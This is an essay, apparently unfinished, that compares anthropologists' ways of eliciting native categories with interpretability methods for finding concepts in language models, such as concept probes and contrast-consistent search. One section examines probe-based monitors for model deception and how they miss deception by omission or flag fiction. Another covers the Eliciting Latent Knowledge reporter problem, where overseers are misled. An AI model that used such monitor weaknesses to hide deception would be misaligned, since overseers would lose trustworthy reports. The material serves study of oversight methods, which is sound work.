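# Recovering a Language Model's Own Categories Without Imposing Human Labels

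## What a category scheme is and how an outsider can distort it

A category scheme is the set of kinds that a person, a group or a language model distinguishes in some domain, and the relations among them. English speakers sort trees into oaks and pines, and relatives into aunts and cousins. Speakers of other languages sort some of these things differently, and a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) may use categories that match no human word. An investigator has to ask about an unfamiliar scheme to learn it, and the way they ask can put their own categories into the answer. Anthropologists met this problem long before language models existed, and their studies of colour words illustrate it.

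### Colour words and the colour chart

In 1955 the anthropologist Harold Conklin described the colour words of the Hanunóo, who live on the Philippine island of Mindoro. According to Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, these words encoded surface texture and sheen as well as the hue, brightness and saturation an English speaker would expect. They contrasted wet, fresh, green things with dry, brittle, yellow ones. Conklin gave the example of a piece of newly cut bamboo, which was shiny, wet and brown but took the "green" word because it was fresh. Someone who studied these words with a card of painted chips would miss this contrast, because the chips are all equally dry.

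Brent Berlin and Paul Kay doubted the common assumption that each language divides the spectrum arbitrarily, which Roger Brown's 1965 textbook *Social Psychology* had presented without any data. Berlin had learned the colour words of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and Kay those of Tahitian, and both had found this easier than the assumption implied. They sent graduate students around the San Francisco Bay Area with a chart of Munsell colour chips, 8 rows by 40 columns plus a scale of greys. Speakers of 20 languages marked on it the range of each basic colour word and its best example. The ranges differed a good deal, even between speakers of one language, but the best examples clustered. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Berlin and Kay reported eleven recurring categories and a rough order in which languages acquire them: black and white, then red, then green and yellow in either order,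 then blue, then brown, and last purple, pink, orange and grey.

*World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, describes a later and much larger study, which collected colour-naming data from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. The interviewers showed the 330 chips one at a time in random order, instead of using the original chart, where similar colours sit side by side. Boster explains that the chart's arrangement biased the results toward categories that form one connected block.

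The general pattern held, but some of the details were wrong. Some languages turned out to have a single word for yellow and green, which the early versions of the sequence did not allow, and Kay and his colleagues now recognise five routes instead of two. Their physiological explanation has not held up either. They had traced the best examples to colour-sensitive cells in the visual system, but the axes of that system lie closer to cherry–teal and chartreuse–violet than to red–green and yellow–blue. Boster still finds the history heartening because a common pattern survives in about six times as many languages, and that seems fair. The regularity also remained when random presentation removed the grid from the naming task. However, the survey's interviewers still used the full chart to collect best examples, asking people to point to them.

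John Lucy, whose critique Levinson (2001) summarises in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, objected to the choice of stimuli and words as well as the layout. If investigators pick stimuli that suit English and then admit only words that behave like English colour words, they may be bound to find systems that look like English. People shown a set of vivid chips will adapt whatever vocabulary they have to describe them. The results can be orderly, because human eyes are much alike, but still reveal little about what the words mean in ordinary use.

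Levinson tested the theory on Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea, where about 3,500 people speak Yélî Dnye. Their expression for white is the name of the white cockatoo said twice, one expression for red is the name of a red parrot said twice, and an expression for green means something like "fresh tree leaf". Seven speakers were shown the survey's colour chips one at a time and left an average of 40 per cent unnamed, although Levinson counted even answers such as "not really red" as names. One speaker declined to name 72 per cent. When mostly the same people outlined the ranges of their better-established terms on the full chart, the unnamed share rose to 69 per cent. Part of the increase comes from the rules, since the chart task allowed about six expressions per speaker and the chip task about ten. But the ranges also became smaller, neater and more geometrical when people drew them with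 a pencil.

The Rossel results supported some of Berlin and Kay's findings. The words for white, black and red looked the most like established colour terms, and the best examples of black, white, red and yellow mostly fell near the predicted spots. But the results did not support the assumption that every language divides up the whole of colour. The sample was only seven speakers, but other work also counts against the assumption. In one study, English speakers named 95 per cent of an array of 65 chips, while speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, named 25 per cent.

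### Emic, etic and four points of entry

The p in "pin" comes with a puff of breath and the p in "spin" does not. English speakers treat the two as one sound, while in Hindi the puff can turn one word into another. A phonetic description records the puff in both languages, and a phonemic description records it as a distinction only in Hindi. In 1954 the linguist Kenneth Pike used the endings of those two terms to name two ways of describing human behaviour. An emic description uses the distinctions that the people under study make, and an etic description uses distinctions that the investigator brings.

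Conklin's account of fresh and dry things aims to be emic, while a chip's position on the Munsell chart is etic. Etic description is useful because nobody could compare 110 languages without a common set of items. It does harm when investigators present their own distinctions as the respondents'. By Boster's account, cognitive anthropology began as a revolt against this practice. After the Second World War, the anthropologist George Peter Murdock had graduate students at Yale code hundreds of societies for traits such as wall construction, marriage and kinship. The students felt that the codes poorly represented how the members of those societies understood themselves, and set out to find methods that would record the native view without distorting it.

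An investigator's categories can enter a study through the items, the question, the units of analysis and the labels. Colour provides an example of each.

The items are whatever the respondent has to sort or name. Munsell chips differ only in hue, lightness and saturation, so a respondent cannot use them to show that sheen matters. The World Color Survey shuffled the chips, which removed a bias in how they were arranged, but the chips themselves stayed the same, so this limitation remained.

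Yélî Dnye has no general word for "colour". Younger people who know some English can ask "What *kala* is it?", but the ordinary question is closer to "Its body, what is it like?", and a good answer may concern size or taste. To get colour words reliably, a researcher has to narrow the question, and in doing so already assumes that colour is a domain.

The unit of analysis determines what counts as one category. Berlin and Kay's pattern appeared only once they defined categories by best examples, because the boundaries were too variable. They also had to decide which words were basic. Their criteria included that a basic term be a single unit of meaning, apply to more than a narrow class of objects, and come readily to mind. Levinson tried several such criteria on the Rossel expressions and got a different list each time. Grammatical form gave white, black, red and dark red, while consistency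 of naming gave black, white and green. If a colour term must no longer refer to an object, perhaps only black qualifies.

Labels come last and are easy to overlook. The islanders' term "fresh tree leaf" is a comparison with leaves, and its best examples on the chart are darker than the supposedly universal green because rainforest leaves are dark. Once an investigator has written "green" beside it, readers will suppose that the term names a hue.

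### Activations, directions and probes

An investigator can record all of a language model's internal computation, which is impossible with an islander. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. No engineer assigns meanings to these numbers. Training adjusts the model until it predicts text well, and any categories that form inside it along the way have no names.

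An activation is a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which some property may vary. If activations for French text lie toward one end of a line and activations for English text toward the other, a new activation's position along the line is evidence of the text's language. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect properties in this way. Ordinary probes are supervised, meaning that researchers train them on examples somebody has already labelled.

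Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a classifier to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations. They label each prompt in a list 1 if it belongs to the concept and 0 if it does not. As few as 64 prompts can be enough. They run the prompts through the model and save the last token's activation at every layer. At each layer, they train a predictor *f* to estimate the label from an activation *a*, then extract a direction *c* from *f*. A final classifier combines the positions along *c* from all the layers to decide whether a prompt belongs to the concept.

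There are several ways to get from marked examples to a direction. The simplest is to average the activations of the examples marked 1, average those marked 0, and subtract. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists this "difference in means" alongside four others: principal components analysis, linear regression, logistic regression and the recursive feature machine. Beaglehole and colleagues favour the last of these. They fit a nonlinear predictor to the *n* labelled activations and compute the matrix

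M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇f(aᵢ) points the way in which the prediction rises fastest at example *i*. Then they refit the predictor with distances stretched according to M, so that directions that mattered count for more, and repeat. The top eigenvector of the final M, which is the single direction to which the predictor is most sensitive, becomes *c*.

The method works well by the usual measures. On HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucinations (fluent output that is false), it reached about 94 per cent accuracy using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the same model in words gave 60 per cent accuracy, and asking OpenAI's larger GPT-4o gave 65 per cent. The researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of *c* to its activations as it writes. With the right direction, Llama describes the American football player Cam Newton as a mathematician and the author of the *Principia*.

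A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the team searched for 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of marriage, of insects, of buttons), experts, moods, preferences for places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. To find "conspiracy theorist", the method uses 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that are not. Some other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, search activations for patterns without any labels. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, compares these to fishing with a big net and says his team is instead "going in with bait for the right species of fish."

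Testing a model for a preselected concept is a good way to find out whether it represents that concept, but a poor way to survey the model's own categories. The researchers chose the prompts, and therefore the items to be classified, and asked only whether each text belonged to a given concept. For one benchmark, FAVA, they asked only whether a text contained at least one hallucination, so the test could not reveal whether the model distinguishes several kinds. They used one direction per layer for steering. The labels, such as "conspiracy theorist" and "fear of buttons", existed before the model processed any prompts. Success with all 512 concepts would not show that the model itself treats fears and moods as separate classes, or that it has a category for fear of buttons. Similarly, the fact that Rossel islanders can name a colour chip does not show that they have a domain of colour.

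Steering is some evidence against this worry. If adding *c* makes the output conspiratorial, then *c* has some effect on the model's own computation and is more than a pattern in the labels, though it is hard to say how much more. Telling English from Chinese is trivial because the characters differ, and there is no obvious reason why a direction that tells them apart should also make a model translate. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open problem. The direction also depends on the method used to find it. When the task was to translate Python into JavaScript, the direction from principal components analysis produced no valid programs, while the recursive feature machine did best overall.

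### A monitor for "deception"

One way to detect when a language model is deceiving its user is to train a probe on examples that human readers have marked as deceptive, and to raise an alarm whenever the probe's score is high. But the model's internal states may distinguish between stating a falsehood and leaving out a fact so that the listener draws the wrong conclusion, even though English speakers call both deception. If most of the marked examples are falsehoods, the probe may detect only falsehoods and miss deception by omission. Or the model may represent lies, fiction and role-play in much the same way, in which case the probe will also raise alarms for harmless stories. In either case, the probe could still have performed very well on the marked examples.

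*Aggregate and conquer* contains a mild case of this. The researchers trained two kinds of single-layer probe on the same labelled question-and-answer data from HaluEval, one using logistic regression and the other a recursive feature machine. The probes had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.92 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses). When the researchers applied the same directions to hallucinations in general, the logistic probe's score fell to 0.24 and the other's to 0.67. Both probes had closely matched the "hallucination" labels in the HaluEval data, but they drew the boundary of the category differently outside it.

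People can decline to apply a category that doesn't fit. The Rossel islanders left two in five color chips unnamed, and Levinson learned more from those omissions than from many of the names. A probe of this kind, however, returns a score for every input, even when the human category makes no sense in the model's terms.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe a general version of the problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might trick the cameras, and the system's internal state might represent the theft. The overseers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter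 that accurately translates the internal state does no better than one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead, which is when the overseers need an accurate answer.

An ontology mismatch makes this harder. A system's ontology is the set of things and kinds it uses to model the world, and it may not match the human one. If the system predicts the scene by tracking something much finer than objects, there may be no single part of its internal state that stands for the diamond, and "still there" may have no settled translation. The overseers would be like a visitor to Rossel who insists on knowing what colour a thing is. They would get an answer, but might not notice that their question had partly shaped it.

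### Anthropologists and language models

A few researchers have already tried to apply anthropology to machine learning. *The Thick Machine* (Munk, Olesen and Jacomy, 2022) revisits a dispute between the ethnoscientists of the 1960s and Clifford Geertz, their best-known critic. The ethnoscientists, as the early cognitive anthropologists called themselves, hoped to write down rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. Geertz thought anthropology should interpret what people do rather than search for laws. Munk and colleagues trained a neural network on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict which emoji reaction went with each comment, and had human players attempt the same task. Both reached 51 per cent accuracy and failed in roughly the same ways. The network could therefore pass for a native about as well as the players could, but it yielded none of the rules the ethnoscientists had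 wanted. Munk and colleagues instead used its mistakes to find ambiguous exchanges that an ethnographer might want to interpret. Their result is also a warning for anyone who studies categories through prediction, because a classifier can reproduce people's choices without revealing the scheme behind them.

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025), in *Toward cultural interpretability*, propose a joint field between linguistic anthropology and interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what models have learned and why they behave as they do. Their evidence is one 2023 transcript of a conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. When Roose asked for its code name, the chatbot refused, but softened the refusal with an apology and a reason, as an English speaker would. Later, before declaring its love for him, it asked, "Can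 I tell you a secret?" Jones and colleagues infer that the underlying model had learned representations of politeness, repetition and other conversational skills. They suggest three themes for further work: relativity (how languages differ, for example in whether speakers must mark the source of what they report), variation (how dialects and styles differ), and indexicality (how word choice signals who is speaking to whom).

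The proposal is attractive, but it leaves most of the work on categories undone. It analyses only conversation, and the three researchers grant that some of their readings remain conjecture without a look inside the model. The categories they find are also ones that analysts devised. "Politeness", for example, with its preferred and dispreferred replies, comes from a theory published by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. The transcript doesn't show whether the model groups those behaviours together or divides them in some other way. Finding out requires a procedure in which the respondent does the sorting. Ethnoscientists and their successors collected names that exclude one another (contrast sets), asked which of three terms was the odd one out (triad tests), and had people sort things into piles (pile sorts).

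## Disease names among the Subanun: contrast sets

In the mid-1950s, Yale was the centre of American structural linguistics, and Murdock's students were coding societies there. Linguists describing a new language find out which sounds and forms its speakers keep apart, rather than looking for the cases of Latin grammar. Charles Frake, then a student at Yale, thought anthropologists should study the rest of a culture the same way. In a 1977 talk printed in *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake* (Cole, Dore and colleagues, 2015), he recalled the attitude that if people in the field are always talking about plants, you don't tell them to shut up just because you came to learn about kinship.

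Frake worked among the Subanun, who farm forest clearings in the mountains of western Mindanao, in the Philippines. *The diagnosis of disease among the Subanun of Mindanao* (Frake, 1961) analyses the words they use to deal with illness. When someone falls ill, people have to decide which disease it is, because the name guides the choice of treatment.

*The ethnographic study of cognitive systems* (Frake, 1962) explains what is wrong with the obvious way to study disease names, which is to point at a sore, ask what it is called, and write the medical term beside the answer. This method assumes that the world is already divided into the same things for everybody, so that only the labels of two languages remain to be matched. Anthropologists who used it filled their books with native words in brackets. As an example, Frake made up a sentence about grasses whose grains are used for beads, with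 a Subanun word after almost every noun, and asked what a reader was supposed to get out of the Subanun words. The method would do more damage with diseases, since the researcher would be using medical terms to decide in advance what counted as one disease.

### From questions to contrast sets

Frake began instead with the questions that people ask each other. When Subanun hear that a neighbour is ill, they ask what illness it is, and other Subanun know what sort of answer is wanted. An ethnographer can treat the question as a frame with an empty slot and record every answer that people accept in it. Duane Metzger and Gerald Williams, who used the method in the Mexican town of Tenejapa in the 1960s, printed their question frames next to the answers, in the language of the interviews, so that readers could see what had prompted each answer. Frake wanted fieldworkers to collect the questions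 as well as the answers. The title of his 1964 paper on the subject, *Notes on Queries in Ethnography*, plays on *Notes and Queries on Anthropology*, the British handbook that supplied travellers and fieldworkers with questions to ask.

The next step is to find out which answers exclude one another. Frake's example was an American lunch counter, where a customer may complain that something is not a hamburger but a hot dog, though nobody would complain that it is a rainbow. Rules for what counts as a hamburger therefore have to distinguish it from a hot dog but can ignore rainbows. Answers that fit the same question and exclude one another form a contrast set. *Cognitive Design* (Watson, 2005) credits this idea to the cognitive anthropologists of the 1950s. The range of a word depends on the other words in its set, so a visitor who has seen twenty cases of one disease still does not know where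 it stops until someone identifies another case as a different disease.

Finally, the ethnographer asks what separates the members of the set. Frake could not lay diseases side by side like colour chips, so he relied heavily on what people told him about the differences. One branch of the Subanun skin-disease terms, with Frake's English glosses, is roughly as follows.

| Question | Some of the answers that exclude one another |
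|---|---|
| What kind of skin disease (*nuka*) is it? | rash, inflammation, sore (*beldut*), ringworm |
| What kind of sore (*beldut*) is it? | distal ulcer (*telemaw*), proximal ulcer (*baga*), spreading sore, simple sore (*beldut*) |
| What kind of distal ulcer (*telemaw*) is it? | shallow, deep |

The word *beldut* appears in two rows. In the first it covers sores of every kind and contrasts with ringworm. In the second it covers only simple sores and contrasts with ulcers. English speakers rarely notice that they do the same with "man", which contrasts with "animal" in one conversation, "woman" in another and "boy" in a third. If one person looks at a foot and says *beldut* and another says *telemaw*, they may agree about the foot but be answering different questions. An ethnographer who wrote down only the answers would wrongly record that they disagreed.

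The terms in the second row differ by where the sore is (far out on a limb or nearer the trunk), how serious it is, and whether it spreads. "Distal" and "proximal" are Frake's words, borrowed from anatomy. *Telemaw* is a single ordinary word that does not itself express distance from the trunk, so the gloss sounds more technical than the Subanun term.

Frake's informants rarely disagreed about what made one disease different from another, but they did disagree about how to diagnose particular patients. In a passage that the medical anthropologist Young reprints, Frake observed that symptoms vary continuously and do not fit into separate categories, so that a diagnosis "may evoke considerable debate". This complicates any test of whether people share a category scheme. Asking villagers only to name cases might suggest that they had no common scheme, while asking only for definitions would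 not show how much they argue when applying it. The studies of colour similarly found good agreement about best examples but little about boundaries.

### Eight pronouns

Asking people how two terms differ works less well when they have never had to put the difference into words. The ethnoscientists used componential analysis for such cases, describing each term by its values on a few dimensions. Boster explains that they copied the procedure from the study of speech sounds. The analyst takes a set of contrasting terms, assigns whatever they all share to the larger category they belong to, and looks for the fewest attributes that distinguish them.

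A clear example is Conklin's 1962 analysis of the pronouns of the Hanunóo, whose colour words depended on wetness and dryness. Three yes-or-no distinctions separate the eight pronouns: whether the group a pronoun refers to includes the speaker, whether it includes the hearer, and whether it is minimal, meaning that no smaller group would have the same answers to the first two questions.

| Pronoun | Rough meaning | Speaker | Hearer | Minimal |
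|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kuh* | I | yes | no | yes |
| *muh* | you (one person) | no | yes | yes |
| *yah* | he or she | no | no | yes |
| *tah* | you and I | yes | yes | yes |
| *mih* | we, but not you | yes | no | no |
| *yuh* | you (more than one) | no | yes | no |
| *dah* | they | no | no | no |
| *tam* | all of us, you included | yes | yes | no |

European school grammar sorts pronouns by person (first, second, third) and number (singular, plural), which gives six places and puts *tah*, *mih* and *tam* in the same one. A grammarian could separate them by adding a dual number for groups of two, and a distinction between a "we" that includes the hearer and one that does not. But because this scheme still counts people, as European grammars do, the language would seem to have a dual for "you and I" and for nothing else, which is a strange gap. Conklin's third distinction removes the gap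 by grouping *tah* with "I" and "he or she". *Tah* refers to two people, but two is the fewest that can include both speaker and hearer.

The Hanunóo supplied the eight words and the facts about whom each one covers, but the three distinctions came from Conklin, so they need evidence of their own. The exact fit between the words and the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because three yes-or-no distinctions always make eight places, and eight words can fill those places in 40,320 ways. Conklin's arrangement is convincing because each column has one plain meaning that holds for all eight words, and because a listener needs to know these things to work out who is meant. Even so, the analysis shows only that three distinctions are enough to predict how the pronouns are used, and speakers could reach the same results in some other way. There is more room for doubt in other domains, such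 as American kin terms, where analysts produced rival sets of dimensions for the same words.

Sets as complete as this turned out to be rare. Boster gives a partly arithmetic reason. If a domain varies in *N* independent yes-or-no ways, a separate word for every combination takes 2ᴺ words, while a word for each value takes only 2*N*, and speakers can combine these words as needed. With three distinctions the totals are eight and six, and with six they are 64 and 12. People refer to combinations of speaker and hearer in almost every sentence, which is enough to justify a short word for each, but few other domains come up so often.

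Boster also argues that when properties vary independently and by degrees, there are no natural clumps to name. His example is soil, which ranges from fine clay to gravel and comes in many colours, with little connection between texture and colour. The K'ekchi Maya corn farmers he worked with sorted it mainly into two kinds, "good earth" and "bad earth". The Subanun skin diseases do not fit this account neatly. Frake describes the symptoms as continuous, yet the Subanun had a detailed vocabulary for them. Perhaps the need to choose a treatment made these divisions useful, as the need to grow corn made the division into good and bad earth useful to the farmers.

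### Hierarchies that nobody holds

An ethnographer can stack several contrast sets into a tree like those in biology textbooks, where *telemaw* is a kind of *beldut* and *beldut* is a kind of *nuka*. Randall (1976), in *How tall is a taxonomic tree*, objected that the stacking may be the ethnographer's work. The usual technique is to ask what something is a kind of, then ask the same question about the answer. Randall compared this with asking what eats a caterpillar, then what eats the bird that eats it, then what eats the cat or hawk that eats the bird. The ethnographer can draw the answers as a diagram with levels, even if the person knew only the separate links and had never thought of the whole chain before.

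Joining the links also assumes that if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. "Kind of" does not always work this way. Many English speakers will say that a scrub oak is a kind of oak and that an oak is a kind of tree, but call the scrub oak in front of them a shrub. When they say that an oak is a kind of tree, they are thinking of a typical oak. An interviewer who asked only about neighbouring links would place scrub oaks under trees without learning that these speakers disagree.

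According to Ellen's summary in *Ethnobiology, Cognition and the Structure of Prehension* (1986), Randall concluded that such trees are a result of classifying behaviour and do not show how people store what they know. Frake's contrast sets for disease terms withstand this objection, because they rest on people's refusal to apply two names at once in answer to one question, but the levels are less secure. In the branch above, the diagram works only if the analyst splits *beldut* into a general and a particular sense. A simple check is to skip a level and ask people whether a *telemaw* is a kind of *nuka*. If they hesitate, the tree has more levels than their own scheme.

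Ellen, who studied how the Nuaulu of Seram in eastern Indonesia classify animals, took the criticism further. He pointed out that in ordinary life people rarely ask "is *x* a kind of *y*?" or how many kinds of *y* there are. Such questions largely determine their answers, and so do sorting tasks that make people divide things repeatedly, because these can only produce hierarchies. People also often say that a thing is more *x* than *y*, or that it is a *sort* of bird, with the stress on "sort", and asking for a definition removes that vagueness. Ethnographers then tidied up the answers, sometimes by setting aside statements as one informant's peculiarity. The resulting folk taxonomies looked to Ellen like an etic model of the emic, built by people who had decided beforehand what it should contain.

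His notebooks held fragments, some of which contradicted each other. Nothing in them suggested that the Nuaulu had a single classification of animals. He says plainly that he constructed one from the data and that the same data might allow others. He compares this to drawing a map. Someone who finds their way across country by habit can draw a map of the route when asked, and the map may be good, even though they never used one on the way.

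Ellen thought that all people can sort things into kinds of kinds, as a taxonomy does, though some societies do so much more than others. He found that taxonomy suited Nuaulu birds and reptiles well, but mammals, invertebrates and fungi less well. So the mistake is to treat it as the general form of human classification. He advised ethnographers to spend more time listening to people talk about animals and, when they use a technique that favours one kind of result, to try others that might produce a different one. That seems right, because applying a single technique more carefully will not reveal the bias it introduces.

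Frake came to much the same view of question frames, and Ellen cites him for it. In the 1977 conversation, he took some of the blame for readers treating his early papers as cookbooks. He said he had never worked by sitting a person down and asking how many kinds there were of this and that. His ideas came from many sources, as they do in any fieldwork, and he used the formal questions later to check them. On this account, a contrast set organises what an ethnographer has heard so that someone can test it. He also accepted that many categories have good members and doubtful ones. His account is a reasonable defence of how he worked, but it does not cover a study that consists of little except the questions.

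### Distinctions without names

Roger Keesing, in *Paradigms Lost* (1972), also objected that a list of contrasting terms describes how people talk, and people distinguish many things they have no words for. Boster's corn farmers, for example, name only two kinds of soil, but they probably notice more, since they depend on it for their living.

The ethnoscientists had partly allowed for this. In the passage that Boster quotes from his 1962 paper, Frake recommends terms only as a "fruitful beginning point", and only to the extent that people code their knowledge in language. By 1967 Berlin, Breedlove and Raven had found that Tzeltal speakers separate plants from animals without a name for either class. Frake later studied categories that show in people's reactions. When he studied how the Yakan, another people of the southern Philippines, enter a house, he noticed that onlookers took some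 ways of entering as hostile and laughed at others. From those responses he inferred a convention and a distinction between two ways of breaking it, whether or not anyone could have stated the rule.

He still thought that an ethnographer would lose more by no longer listening to what people say than by relying on it. His example, which he admitted exaggerating, came from a study of two villages in the Italian Alps. The rule in the German-speaking village was that one son inherits the whole farm, and the rule in the other was that all the children get a share. Land was so scarce that each village broke its rule about half the time, so an observer who only counted divided farms would have found no difference between them. But when a farm was divided, people in the German-speaking village asked what else they could have done, while people in the other village said that this was how it should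 be.

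## Truth in language models: contrast pairs without labels

What people in the two Alpine villages said about divided farms revealed their inheritance rules, but what a language model writes is weaker evidence of what it represents. A model trained to imitate human text will repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce answers that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to get answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, without using its output or any labels. They relied on the fact that "Yes" and "No" answer the same question and exclude one another, which is the property that defines Frake's contrast sets.

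### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from a list of questions with clear answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in only one respect. In this case, one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher saves the activation at the last token of each without recording which text is true.

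The two activations in a pair differ for two reasons. The texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. The difference in wording is usually the larger, so the researcher removes it before looking for the other. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts with their own average:

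φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ is the raw activation, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. Afterwards the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form separate clusters.

Next comes the probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), which measures an activation's position along a direction θ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher reads this number as the probability that the text is true. Instead of learning θ and b from labelled examples, CCS chooses them to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

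L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is smallest when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.8 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 for "Are cats mammals? No". The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. To get an answer, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75, and reads anything above one half as "Yes". Other outputs for the same pair would give these losses:

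| p⁺ ("Yes" text) | p⁻ ("No" text) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it cannot identify which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which requires knowing the correct answers. They pointed out that statements joined by "and" could, in principle, show which group is "Yes".

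"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. The averages leave out one model because its training had included nine of the datasets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search (CCS) was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for answers read from the models' output probabilities and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, so what it had found was not specific to one dataset.

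Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, placing several wrongly answered questions before the real one and expecting the model to continue the pattern. The prompts had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so CCS seems to have read what the model represented even as its output became less accurate. The unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because the researchers found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

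They also tried principal components analysis (PCA), which does not use the loss and instead finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences between paired activations, PCA reached 70.1 per cent. Most of the success therefore came from building and normalising the pairs, and the consistency requirements added about one percentage point.

### Arbitrary features satisfy the same loss

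Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be consistent under negation. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a language model besides truth would have this consistency.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, by using a property *h* that has nothing to do with truth. For example, *h* could be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, with the probe outputting *h* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "No" text. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the outputs are 0 and 1. They add up to one and the smaller is 0, so the loss is exactly zero, even though the probe gives the wrong answer. Its answer to every other question also depends only on the number of words.

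A second theorem covers probes with intermediate outputs. Given any probe and any list of desired answers, replace each output *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions where the probe's answer differs from the list. The new probe gives the desired answers and has the same loss. (The proof uses a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low outputs.)

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A probe that reads a single direction can express only what the activations already contain, and training might still favour truth among those options, though nothing in the loss gives a reason to expect this. Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly reporting results for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

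The first experiment used film reviews, each with a question about whether it was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, when it was added. PCA, a clustering method and a substantial share of the CCS probes instead sorted the texts by the random word, with perfect accuracy.

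A probe that responded only to "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same output, so its loss would be high. To keep the loss low, a probe must give a high output to texts with "positive" and "Banana" and to texts with "negative" and "Shed", and a low output to the other two combinations. The activations must therefore have contained a direction for this combination of the answer and the random word. English has no name for the class, and it would be rash to call it one of the model's categories, but the activations varied strongly enough along this direction for three different methods to find it.

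The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it stated, at random, that Alice thought the review positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive or negative. To get a similarly clear result with a model trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion several times. They add that the probes may not have tracked anyone's opinion, since probes that only checked whether the last "positive" or "negative" matched the one in Alice's sentence would have behaved the same way.

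A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and in the examples Alice gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer, as Alice would have, while doing well on other topics. The rest gave the right answer, although all the probes differed only in their random starting points. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers in this case.

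Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. A researcher with no labels could not know which prompt to use. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was present in the activations even when the unsupervised methods found something else.

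CCS specifies the form of a concept but not its content, just as three yes-or-no distinctions did not by themselves determine where each Hanunóo pronoun belonged. CCS finds whatever varies most between the paired activations after normalisation has removed the difference in wording. The salience problem is that this method recovers truth only if truth is the most prominent difference left, and the loss does not show whether it is.

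### Searching for a concept by its relations

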